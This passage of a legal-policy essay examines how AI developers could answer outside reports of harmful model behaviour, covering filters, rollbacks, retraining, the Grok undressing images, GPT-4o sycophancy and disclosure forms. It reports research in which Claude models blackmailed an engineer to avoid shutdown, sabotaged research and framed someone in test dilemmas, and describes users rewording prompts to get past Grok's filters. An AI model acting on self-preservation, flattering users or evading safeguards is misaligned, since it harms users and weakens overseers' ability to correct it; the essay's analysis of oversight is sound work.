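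The notices in this study are more than ten years old, so the exact percentages may be out of date. The incentives behind the notices have changed less. Sending a copyright notice is still cheap, and a careless sender still risks little.

### The over-removal objection

Critics of notice systems fear, as the judges in *Zeran* did, that platforms will remove lawful content to protect themselves. Providers told Urban and colleagues that copyright damages were high enough to put a company out of business. X removed 25 pictures at the request of fictitious people, which is consistent with this account.

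The counter-notice, copyright law's main safeguard against wrongful removals, has done little to help. Providers described it as impractical and rarely used, and Urban and colleagues found no use of it in either of their samples. Few removals may have been wrong, but users also have good reason to give up even with a strong case, because objecting means waiting at least ten business days and risking a lawsuit. If the host then refuses to restore the material, the user's remedy is to sue the host, which many hosts try to rule out in their terms of service.

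The German evidence is more mixed. Critics expected NetzDG, with fines of up to €50 million, to make platforms remove almost anything that people complained about. But in the first half of 2018, YouTube reported acting on about 27% of the items in complaints under the law, Facebook on 21% and Twitter on 11%. These figures do not show whether the removals were correct, and they come from companies that wanted to look careful. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the prediction in *Zeran*, that platforms would simply remove whatever they were notified about.

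Truong and colleagues reproduce data from the Future of Free Speech project, which tracked comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the comments that disappeared, the legal share ranged from 87.5% on YouTube in France to 99.7% on Facebook in Germany. These high shares are weak evidence that legal notices lead platforms to remove lawful speech, because some authors deleted their own comments and platforms also remove a great deal of lawful speech under their own rules.

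Comparisons between countries give mixed evidence of over-removal. On Facebook, 0.6% of comments disappeared in Germany and 0.5% in Sweden, which had no comparable deadline. On YouTube, comments disappeared nearly three times as often in Germany as in Sweden. To measure over-removal properly, researchers would need to know which removals followed a notice and whether the content was lawful, and none of these studies has both.

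In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove illegal content. As Truong and colleagues explain, the Council reasoned that it is often not obvious whether content is illegal, and that the deadline left no time for a judge to decide.

The objection is strongest against a rule that punishes only one kind of mistake. It is weaker as an argument for having no duty at all, because X's neglect of the nudity reports shows that victims are left unprotected when a platform can safely ignore a notice. To correct the imbalance, Urban and colleagues propose that senders swear to the accuracy of the whole claim, that users whose material was wrongly removed can recover damages more easily, and that hosts restore material without the ten-day wait. They would also reduce the damages that make hosts so cautious. Congress did the opposite in the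 Take It Down Act, which gives platforms immunity for mistaken removals made in good faith.

The Digital Services Act's free appeals and its suspension of people who abuse notices are more promising, and suspension would have been useful against Ella Miller. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms could remove obvious violations at once and make doubtful posts less visible while staff review them. This would limit both kinds of harm, but users may not know that their posts have been made less visible and that they can appeal.

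### Who can see the records

Research on notices depends heavily on which companies disclose them. Google's notices dominate the copyright research because Google has published them for longer than anyone else. Urban and colleagues therefore recommended a central archive for all copyright notices and counter-notices. The European database is a step in that direction because it does not rely on voluntary disclosure, but platforms still decide how to fill it in. They attribute more than 99% of removals to breaches of their own terms rather than to illegality, so they don't have to make a legal assessment. The half a million records that Truong and colleagues analyzed may therefore be a poor sample of illegal content. The researchers excluded X because its entries showed suspicious patterns.

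The database's most serious gap is that it doesn't record when a platform first learned of a post, only when the user posted it and when the platform removed it. A platform that ignored a notice for nine months therefore looks the same as one that removed a nine-month-old post within an hour of learning about it. Truong and colleagues want platforms to also report the date of detection or notice. A law for AI developers could require them from the start to record when they received a notice, when they reached a decision, and when any correction took effect.

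## What can a developer do to a deployed model after a report?

A developer cannot delete a behavior from a model the way a platform deletes a photograph. A language model generates each word partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get a harmless answer in one conversation and a dangerous one in the next. The tendency to give the dangerous answer comes from the billions of numbers that make up the model, which also produce its useful answers.

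If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000, it gives such advice about 1,000 times a day. An engineer who received a report and ran 1,000 ordinary conversations to look for the fault would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

Users can also get around a block by rewording their requests. Elon Musk once challenged users to get past the image restrictions on Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI builds into X. Several quickly did, according to an NPR report excerpted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, said in the report that motivated users find other words for whatever a company has blocked.

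Developers have many options after a report. The quickest change only the product around the model, while the slower ones change or replace the model itself.

### Filters and instructions

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's reply before the user sees it. It may look for words on a list or use a second, smaller model to recognize harmful text. Adding a phrase to a list can take minutes, but training a model to recognize a category of harm takes much longer.

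A crude filter can stop a model from writing a person's name in any context, as ChatGPT's did. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer" or one of a handful of other names. Two of the names belonged to people ChatGPT had falsely accused. It had described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal in a bribery case he had helped to expose, and had falsely linked the American law professor Jonathan Turley to sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and unblocked the name within days.

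Hood had threatened to sue in 2023, so the block on his name was probably a response to his complaint. It did stop ChatGPT from repeating the false story with his name in it. But ChatGPT could no longer write anything true about him either, or help another Brian Hood with a job application. Anyone could potentially stop it from summarizing a web page by hiding a blocked name there. The filter also applied only to ChatGPT, so other companies' products that used the same model could still produce the names. (The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed a narrower duty, to block specific false statements after notice.)

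A developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. This change takes hours at most and can affect tone and judgment, which a list of words cannot. However, the model may not follow the instructions consistently, especially in a long conversation. An instruction to be cautious about medicine may make the chatbot less useful to a nurse. A deployer that writes its own instructions, as the travel agency might, may not receive the developer's change.

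### Disabled features and restricted accounts: the Grok images

Switching off a feature, such as image editing or web browsing, is nearly as quick as adding a filter and much more reliable, because users can't get around it by rewording their requests. But people who used the feature properly lose it too.

The developer can instead ban certain users, cut off a deployer, or reserve a feature for some customers. In an early example, OpenAI's staff debated whether Replika, a companion app built on its technology, was putting emotionally vulnerable people at risk. The two companies eventually stopped working together, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Restricting accounts can work when a particular user or deployer is the problem, but not when the fault appears in ordinary use.

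X tried both kinds of restriction on Grok. After X launched an image-editing feature in late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). That is about 270,000 a day, so engineers would have had no trouble reproducing the behavior.

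India's technology ministry sent X a formal notice on January 3 (Hendrix and Jahangir, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, 2026). On January 9, Grok told users that only paying subscribers could use the image tools (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *The Grok Nudify Controversy*, 2026). This reduced the number of people who could make "undressing" images but did not change what Grok would do for those who paid. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia blocked it on January 11.

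On January 14, 11 days after India's notice, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. But it applied only where such images were illegal, according to SWGfL's *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*.

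The new restrictions did not fully work. Offlimits, a Dutch center on online sexual abuse, sent xAI and X a formal notice on February 4 demanding that they end the function. On March 9 the companies replied that Grok could not produce such content. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualized video of a real person from a single photograph. On March 26 the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, which Offlimits (2026) says is capped at €10 million. Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives, so Offlimits takes the order to mean that xAI may not offer the function anywhere in the world.

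According to Jahangir, xAI argued both that Grok could no longer generate child sexual abuse material and that a 100% guarantee was technically unachievable. No filter can offer such a guarantee, so xAI should not have claimed that Grok could no longer generate the material. A single video was enough to cast doubt on the companies' denial, but it could not show how often Grok was still making such videos. A measured failure rate would have been more useful to the court than either the denial or the video.

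Authorities have since asked for different remedies. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the safeguards were still insufficient and recommended that X suspend Grok until they improved, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies disputed the findings. The commissioner also said that the office lacks the powers to enforce the law effectively, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

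Minnesota banned nudification tools from August 1, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI says it disabled the function for users in the state (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). This suggests that xAI could have switched it off for everyone much earlier. The company also reported that its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%, but we can't tell from that figure how many of the extra blocked requests were harmless. Gizmodo reports xAI's argument that the law covers pictures of shirtless men, swimwear and satire, including an image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI challenges it, without deciding whether it is constitutional. xAI has appealed.

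The European Union's ban took effect on December 2. It requires providers to have adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put an AI system on the market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A developer can meet that requirement even if an occasional image gets through, whereas the Dutch order prohibits the images themselves.

The investigations of X as a platform have been slower. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on January 12. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October, had been narrowed to illegal content, and had produced no provisional finding. The European Commission's parallel case, also opened in January, had no outcome by December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's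 three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

### Returning to an earlier version

If an update causes a fault, the developer can restore the previous version of the model. This is quick if that version is still available, but users lose the update's improvements.

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. An update had made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, behavior researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because a hurried switch could have caused new problems.

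Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI responded quickly, with a partial remedy in two days and a full rollback in about four, but the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because it was better at math, science and coding than the one before. OpenAI's leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. It was August before OpenAI released GPT-5, a default model that flattered users less and pushed back against delusions.

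OpenAI fixed the obvious fault in days, but a milder form lasted for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody knows how many of them would have been helped by a return to an older version. Still, if a law let developers meet their duty by restoring the previous version, OpenAI would have complied in April.

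### Retraining and narrow fixes

A developer usually has to train the model further to change the tendency itself, by giving it examples of good behavior or rewarding better answers. This can take days or weeks, and then the developer has to test the result. Retraining can also change other behavior unintentionally. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

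The obvious training examples are the ones people have reported. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well.

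Across three tests, on blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training answers also included ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that material.

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of the model in other situations, even though the test results alone suggested that Anthropic had nearly fixed the problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

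The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The model matched the best result on the tests with about 1/28 as much training material, and it did better in an audit.

These experiments tested older models from one company in invented scenarios, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. They are connected to the Philadelphia tip, though, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent it, was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas. There is no evidence that this training led to the tip, and making up a witness report is very different from blackmail. But a good score on the blackmail test would have been weak evidence of how the model would behave on a police website.

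Narrow fixes are still worth making. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). But a notice usually describes one example, which does not show whether the fault is narrow. A developer should therefore test its correction on cases it did not use in training, perhaps including reports set aside for this purpose. Regulators should not accept good behavior on the complainant's own example as proof that the fault is fixed.

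### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot has retrained it and wants to show that it now gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. The developer runs *n* test conversations and finds no dangerous advice. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations with no dangerous advice. If one conversation does contain dangerous advice, the developer needs about 474,000 in total to reach the same conclusion.

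Even then, the developer has shown only that the fault is rarer than before. The chatbot could still be giving dangerous advice hundreds of times a day. To show that this happens fewer than 10 times a day, the developer would need about 30 million conversations with no dangerous advice in any of them.

The chatbot has 300,000 real conversations every four or five minutes, so finding enough of them is easier than judging them. If an automated checker wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, and staff would have to find the real failures among them. Testing on real conversations also exposes users to any remaining fault.

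The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 300,000 times would mostly show how the model responds to that question. Random conversations also don't show how well the correction works against someone who keeps rewording a request until it succeeds.

A detailed notice can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose several reports show that all the dangerous advice concerns one drug, which comes up in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and that the model fails in 1 of every 100 of those. About 300 trials on that drug without a failure are then enough to show that the failure rate has fallen. The developer should still test questions about other drugs, in case the correction has not carried over to them or the problem is wider than the reports indicated.

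### Removing knowledge or withdrawing the model

Sometimes the problem is something the model has learned, such as a person's home address or the recipe for a toxin. The surest way to remove this material is to train a new model without it, which can take months and be very expensive for a large model. A cheaper method, called unlearning, is to train the existing model not to produce the material. But unlearning often hides the material instead of erasing it, and a little further training can bring it back. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. For example, a model trained to unlearn facts about a dangerous virus may become worse at ordinary biology.

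Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a possible improvement called modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses to particular parts of a model. The developer can switch these parts on or off, but has to build them in during the original training, so the method cannot repair a deployed model that was trained without them.

The last resort is to withdraw the model. Switching it off can take minutes, but an orderly withdrawal takes much longer because deployers need time to move their products to another model and test them. A sudden withdrawal could break all of those products at once, including ones the fault never affected. Some users will also miss the model. When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default, some people complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. The replacement needs testing too, since a model trained in a similar way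 may have the same fault.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer can withdraw a model only if it controls the computers that run it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or switch them off. Users can ignore a corrected version, leave out the filters, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Deleting the original file stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies.

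Unlike a model's behavior, a published model file has a web address, and another company often hosts it, so ordinary notice-and-takedown can work. In June 2022 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a message board known for racist abuse, but people had already downloaded it. A hosting site can use hashes to find identical copies, but hashes miss a model that someone has compressed or retrained, just as they miss an edited image.

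The developer of an open-weight model could still have a duty to stop distributing the faulty version, publish a warning and release a corrected one. It could also alert the companies it knows are using the model. A hosting site could be required to assess notices, display the developer's warning on the model's page, and stop distributing a model when the danger is serious enough. It could also pass the warning on to account holders who had downloaded the file. Companies that run an open-weight model for their own customers can add filters, disable features or withdraw it, like any other deployer.

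Warnings can only help people who want to avoid the fault. If a downloadable model gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, a detailed public warning would also help people who want to make one find the model. In that case, the developer should tell hosting sites and deployers privately first and leave the details out of its public warning.

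## How do outsiders report dangerous model behavior today?

Anyone can report a dangerous answer, such as a wrong dose for a child's medicine, to the main developers through an email address or a feedback form. The report can lead to a correction only if it reaches staff who can act on it. Developers make their firmest promises to people who report security holes in their software, such as a way into the company's servers. Those people can expect an acknowledgment within about three working days, and sometimes a reward.

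The firmer promises come from a reporting process that the software industry has developed over three decades. That process is the closest working model for notices about AI.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the company and gives it time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes the details. OpenAI's policy on security flaws (2025) describes the usual stages. The company acknowledges the report, then checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is (triage). It fixes the flaw while both sides keep it confidential, and then they agree on when to publish. A flaw in software that OpenAI distributes generally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

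When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report to all of them. Parts of the process are already compulsory. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt the process.

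Secrecy protects users only as long as everyone who knows about a flaw keeps quiet. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, leaked before the fix was released. OpenAI and the security firm Calif had separately reported the cause of one of them on August 11, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team had a proposed fix by September 25, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. On October 20, two days before the planned release, screenshots began to circulate, and another security firm publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm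 in August*.

PHP brought the release forward by a day. Early that morning Chainguard, a distributor that received the fix in advance, had shipped it to its own users, which let attackers study it. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified shipping early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes those reports, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, before Chainguard shipped the fix. By the end of the month, the mass hacking that people feared had largely not happened, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

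The problem stayed secret for ten weeks, but the PHP project had lost much more time before that. One of its developers saw the first signs of the problem in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a repair. The PHP Foundation calls this delay a "structural failure". Private reporting relies on the recipient to act, and outsiders can't check whether it is acting while the report stays private.

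### Where AI flaws differ

Calif demonstrated an attack that let strangers run commands on a server through PHP. PHP's designers never intended this, so it was indisputably a flaw. The limits of acceptable model behavior are harder to define, because a blunt answer about fasting, for example, may help one reader and endanger another. Longpre and colleagues point out that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states.

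One solution is to hold the developer to its own description of the model. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, organizers gave participants a document stating what a model was for. Participants filed statistical evidence that the model did not behave as described, and an independent panel settled disputes. The pilot worked, but a developer could leave outsiders little to report by keeping its description vague.

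Model behavior is also harder to reproduce. Users often cannot see which version answered them, and the developer may change the model before anyone tests the claim. After a fix, outsiders may be unable to confirm that the fault ever existed. The public CVE catalog is little help, because OpenAI generally assigns no CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers and excludes model behavior altogether.

A single jailbreak can work on models from several companies. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic argued for a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. But in a disclosure policy that it closed in May, Anthropic (2026) asked anyone who found a flaw in several AI services to report it to each one separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry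 body, announced plans in 2026 to share information beyond its members, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July.

### Twelve reporting systems

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) argues for outside reports because a developer cannot foresee every setting in which people will use its model. Outsiders know about more of those settings, are more independent, and can often respond faster. *FLARE-AI* takes up this argument and, like the earlier paper, accepts reports of any kind of flaw.

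*FLARE-AI* compares 12 reporting systems. Two belong to OpenAI, one to Anthropic and one to Google. The rest belong to security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. One of these, a framework from the intergovernmental OECD, is not yet a public form. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, including people who send reports and people who receive them.

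Many AI researchers did not know that developers' reporting channels existed, or which one to use. Those who found a form often couldn't tell what would happen to their report. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine offer a way to make a report public, and eight coordinate with other organizations. Longpre and colleagues also cite a separate study of AI vendors' policies by Piao, Li and Woods, which found that many vendors had no clearly defined channel.

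Outsiders often cannot tell which problems a form covers. More than one of OpenAI's channels may accept the same problem, while Google defines four categories of prompt-based attack but accepts only three in its reward program. Each organization also uses its own labels for flaws and harms, so reports are hard to combine across organizations.

Reporting forms vary widely in how much information they request. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the form for ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI run by the research organization MITRE, has 53. Longer forms speed up triage but discourage people from finishing them. A longer form also does not necessarily ask the right questions. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and the person's location, but most systems ask only for the model's name. Recipients also want to know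 whether the flaw is already public, but only the CERT and Google forms ask.

The last problem is that some evidence is itself illegal. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for someone who keeps it to prove that a model produced it. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this.

The comparison is slightly out of date. It includes the form from the Anthropic program that closed in May 2026, when Anthropic moved security reports to its bug bounty, which pays for them.

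### One form for many recipients

The researchers offer an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form stops the ordinary report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which questions follow. The form has up to 30 fields but requires only six, so both hurried users and professional testers can use it.

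FLARE-AI then suggests recipients. If the reporter has named a particular model, the list includes its developer, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses who gets the report, or downloads it without sending it. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy. Each report has a standard structure that other organizations' software can read and convert into their own formats.

Academics who advised on the form noticed that some faults, such as sycophancy, look minor in one conversation but become serious across millions. The form therefore asks for separate ratings of harm to individuals and to society. The first reports of GPT-4o's flattery might have looked more urgent if they had included a rating of harm to society.

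FLARE-AI makes a notice easier to send, but it does not oblige anyone to answer. Longpre and colleagues tested the form with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had found, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Their sample report describes how someone extracted part of an OpenAI model through its public interface. Another engineer can repeat that attack from instructions, so it is an easier case than a fault that appears rarely and in different words each time.

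Sending a report to a dozen organizations also makes a leak more likely. For most faults, such as wrong dosage advice, the risk is worth taking because the fault becomes no more dangerous when more people know about it. But someone reporting a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions should first tell only the affected developers and one coordinator.

### What a valid notice would contain

Suppose the parent's chatbot belongs to Nestling, an invented parenting app that runs on an invented model called Corvid 3. When someone asks it to convert 5 milliliters of medicine into kitchen spoons, it sometimes answers "one tablespoon". The right answer is one teaspoon, and a tablespoon holds three times as much. A full notice, based largely on FLARE-AI's fields, might look like this:

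| Part of the notice | The parent's entry | Nearest match in a platform notice |
|---|---|---|
| System | Nestling for Android, version 4.2; the app's information page names Corvid 3 | Web address or other location of the item |
| Time and place | November 3, 2026, 2 to 6 p.m., Ireland; conversation numbers attached | None |
| What happened | The assistant converted 5 ml to one tablespoon; it should have said one teaspoon | Identity of the material |
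| How to repeat it | Exact question attached; 9 wrong answers in 200 new conversations | None |
| Possible harm | No known injury; a child could receive three times the intended dose | Explanation of why the content is illegal, in the EU |
| Others informed | Nestling, the same day; the fault is not public | None |
| Sender | Name, email address, and a statement that the sender believes the notice is accurate | Much the same; US copyright and intimate-image notices also need a signature |

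Reports to platforms have no equivalent to the count of wrong answers. If the assistant fails 4.5% of the time, as the parent's test suggests, an engineer who asks the question 20 times has a 40% chance of seeing only correct answers (0.955<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.40) and might close the report in good faith. An engineer who knows the rate would ask at least 66 times, which gives a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The parent's figure is uncertain, because 9 failures in 200 are consistent with a true rate from about 2.4% to 8.3%, so about 125 tries would be safer.

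A law should not require all of this before a notice counts. Few parents would hold 200 conversations with an app, and the detective who traced invented tips to a booking assistant may have no access to the assistant. A reasonable minimum is the product, the approximate time, what happened, why it is dangerous, and some way to reply. The developer should then have to help supply missing details, as a host must under copyright law when a notice contains the essentials but lacks a signature. For example, Nestling and the developer can look up the model version more easily than the parent can.

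### False reports and floods of copies

PHP's security team now receives far more reports because researchers use AI to look for flaws. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation says that AI now helps check and group reports but that a person makes every decision.

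In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic requires a working demonstration of each flaw. It reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or written by AI. It rewards only the first person to report a given flaw.

These rules suit security holes better than model behavior. A second report of the same hole adds little, but reports of the same wrong dose from 40 unconnected parents show that the fault is common. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that nearly identical reports, with slightly different prompts, could flood a reporting system. They suggested software that recognizes reports with similar meanings. A developer should use such software to group and count the copies rather than discard them.

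An organized campaign could fake that count, perhaps to make a developer block a subject the campaigners dislike. Conversation numbers are a good defense because whoever holds the logs can check whether the conversation took place and what the user typed beforehand. The developer could also stop accepting reports from persistent abusers, as EU platforms must. Neither measure would deter an honest parent from reporting, but requiring a working demonstration might.

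### Protection for people who report

People who deliberately test a model for dangerous behavior may have to break its terms of use, so they need to know that the developer will not sue them. Anthropic's bug bounty policy includes a safe harbor, in which the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith. The policy also puts jailbreaks and harmful answers out of scope, so the promise may not protect someone who tests the model itself. The promise cannot bind a prosecutor or a deployer, and Anthropic does not promise to keep the researcher's account open.

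OpenAI invites reports from "hackers acting in good faith" and requires people who report a security incident to share their information unconditionally. Anthropic refuses safe harbor to anyone who attaches threats or demands for money to a report. These conditions are a reasonable guard against extortion, but they would be less reasonable if a company treated a plan to publish an unrepaired fault as a threat.

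Legislation fills only some of the gaps. US copyright exemptions allow limited research on protected systems, and Longpre and colleagues consider wider safe harbors essential. No company can give someone reporting a model permission to possess child sexual abuse material. Child-safety groups therefore recommended sending the evidence only to authorities such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and filing a separate report that identifies the model without including the material.

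A form's wording alone can discourage people from reporting. FLARE-AI's designers changed a field from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing.

### Who promises an answer

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report of a security flaw within three business days, evaluate it promptly and tell the reporter if it confirms the flaw. OpenAI also aims to acknowledge such reports within three business days. Both companies' security reporting policies exclude ordinary model behavior.

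Anthropic's bug bounty policy lists one email address for reporting jailbreaks and similar concerns, and its Transparency Hub lists another. Anthropic sets no reply time for either. OpenAI refers people to "dedicated channels". OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists a feedback form for unexpected or unwanted behavior but does not commit to answering. Google directs complaints about content to channels outside its reward program, according to Longpre and colleagues.

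OpenAI (2026) narrowed the gap in March with a Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards reports about some kinds of model behavior. It covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, if the harm is plausible and material. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, apart from occasional private programs on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI may also accept a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear remedy, which could include Nestling's wrong dose. But if OpenAI applied its 50% threshold to such flaws, it would reject one that affects 1 conversation in 22.

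Anthropic and OpenAI ask outsiders for more patience than they show other firms. Anthropic asks people who report security flaws to stay silent until it confirms in writing that they may publish, and sets no limit on the wait. When it finds flaws in other companies' software, Anthropic aims to share the details after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or after a patch. OpenAI asks people who report flaws to keep quiet while it works on a fix. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timetable for disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' software, but allows OpenAI to publish without a vendor's consent if the vendor does not respond or fails to act diligently. People who report flaws to OpenAI could fairly ask for the same right.

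Without an acknowledgment, the parent may struggle to prove later that the developer received the warning, or when. Sending a dated, numbered receipt for every report would cost a developer very little, and the FTC has already asked platforms to number requests about intimate images.

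## When does a developer count as knowing?

A law that requires developers to act on what they know has to define what counts as knowing. A dated receipt proves that a warning reached the company, but not that anyone there read or understood it. A company can also learn of a fault without any warning from outside.

Lawyers distinguish several standards of knowledge. A company has actual knowledge if it is aware of the specific harm. It has constructive knowledge if a reasonable company in its position would have known, even if this one did not. It is willfully blind if it believes the harm probably exists and deliberately avoids confirming it.

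In the Nestling example, the company has actual knowledge of the wrong dose once an engineer has seen the app answer "one tablespoon" and recognized the mistake. It may have constructive knowledge if nobody ever tested dosage questions, even though the app is for parents. It is willfully blind if a manager hears that the dosage answers look wrong and cancels the test so that no result is on file.

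American courts have decided what companies knew, and whether it mattered, in cases about television clips, a deep fryer, a terrorist attack and pirated music.

### What YouTube knew about its clips

In *Viacom v. YouTube*, the media company Viacom and other copyright owners sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips that had appeared on the site between 2005 and 2008. YouTube had since removed them all, mostly after receiving notices. The parties disputed whether YouTube had known of the clips earlier and left them up, which would have disqualified it from the safe harbor. Viacom cited evidence that YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of all streams contained copyrighted material.

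The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that general knowledge of infringement was not enough. Cabranes (2012) explained in the court's opinion that the statute requires a host that knows of infringing material to remove it quickly, and a host can only remove items it can identify. If general awareness counted, the host would have an "amorphous obligation" to take reasonable steps.

The safe harbor also excludes a host that is aware of facts that make infringement apparent, which lawyers call red-flag knowledge. The court rejected Viacom's argument that this covered vaguer kinds of awareness, and decided that red-flag knowledge must be as specific as actual knowledge. A host has actual knowledge if it believed that a particular clip was infringing, and red-flag knowledge if it was aware of facts that would have made this obvious to a reasonable person. Red-flag knowledge is narrower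 than ordinary constructive knowledge because it doesn't cover facts that the host was unaware of but could have found by searching.

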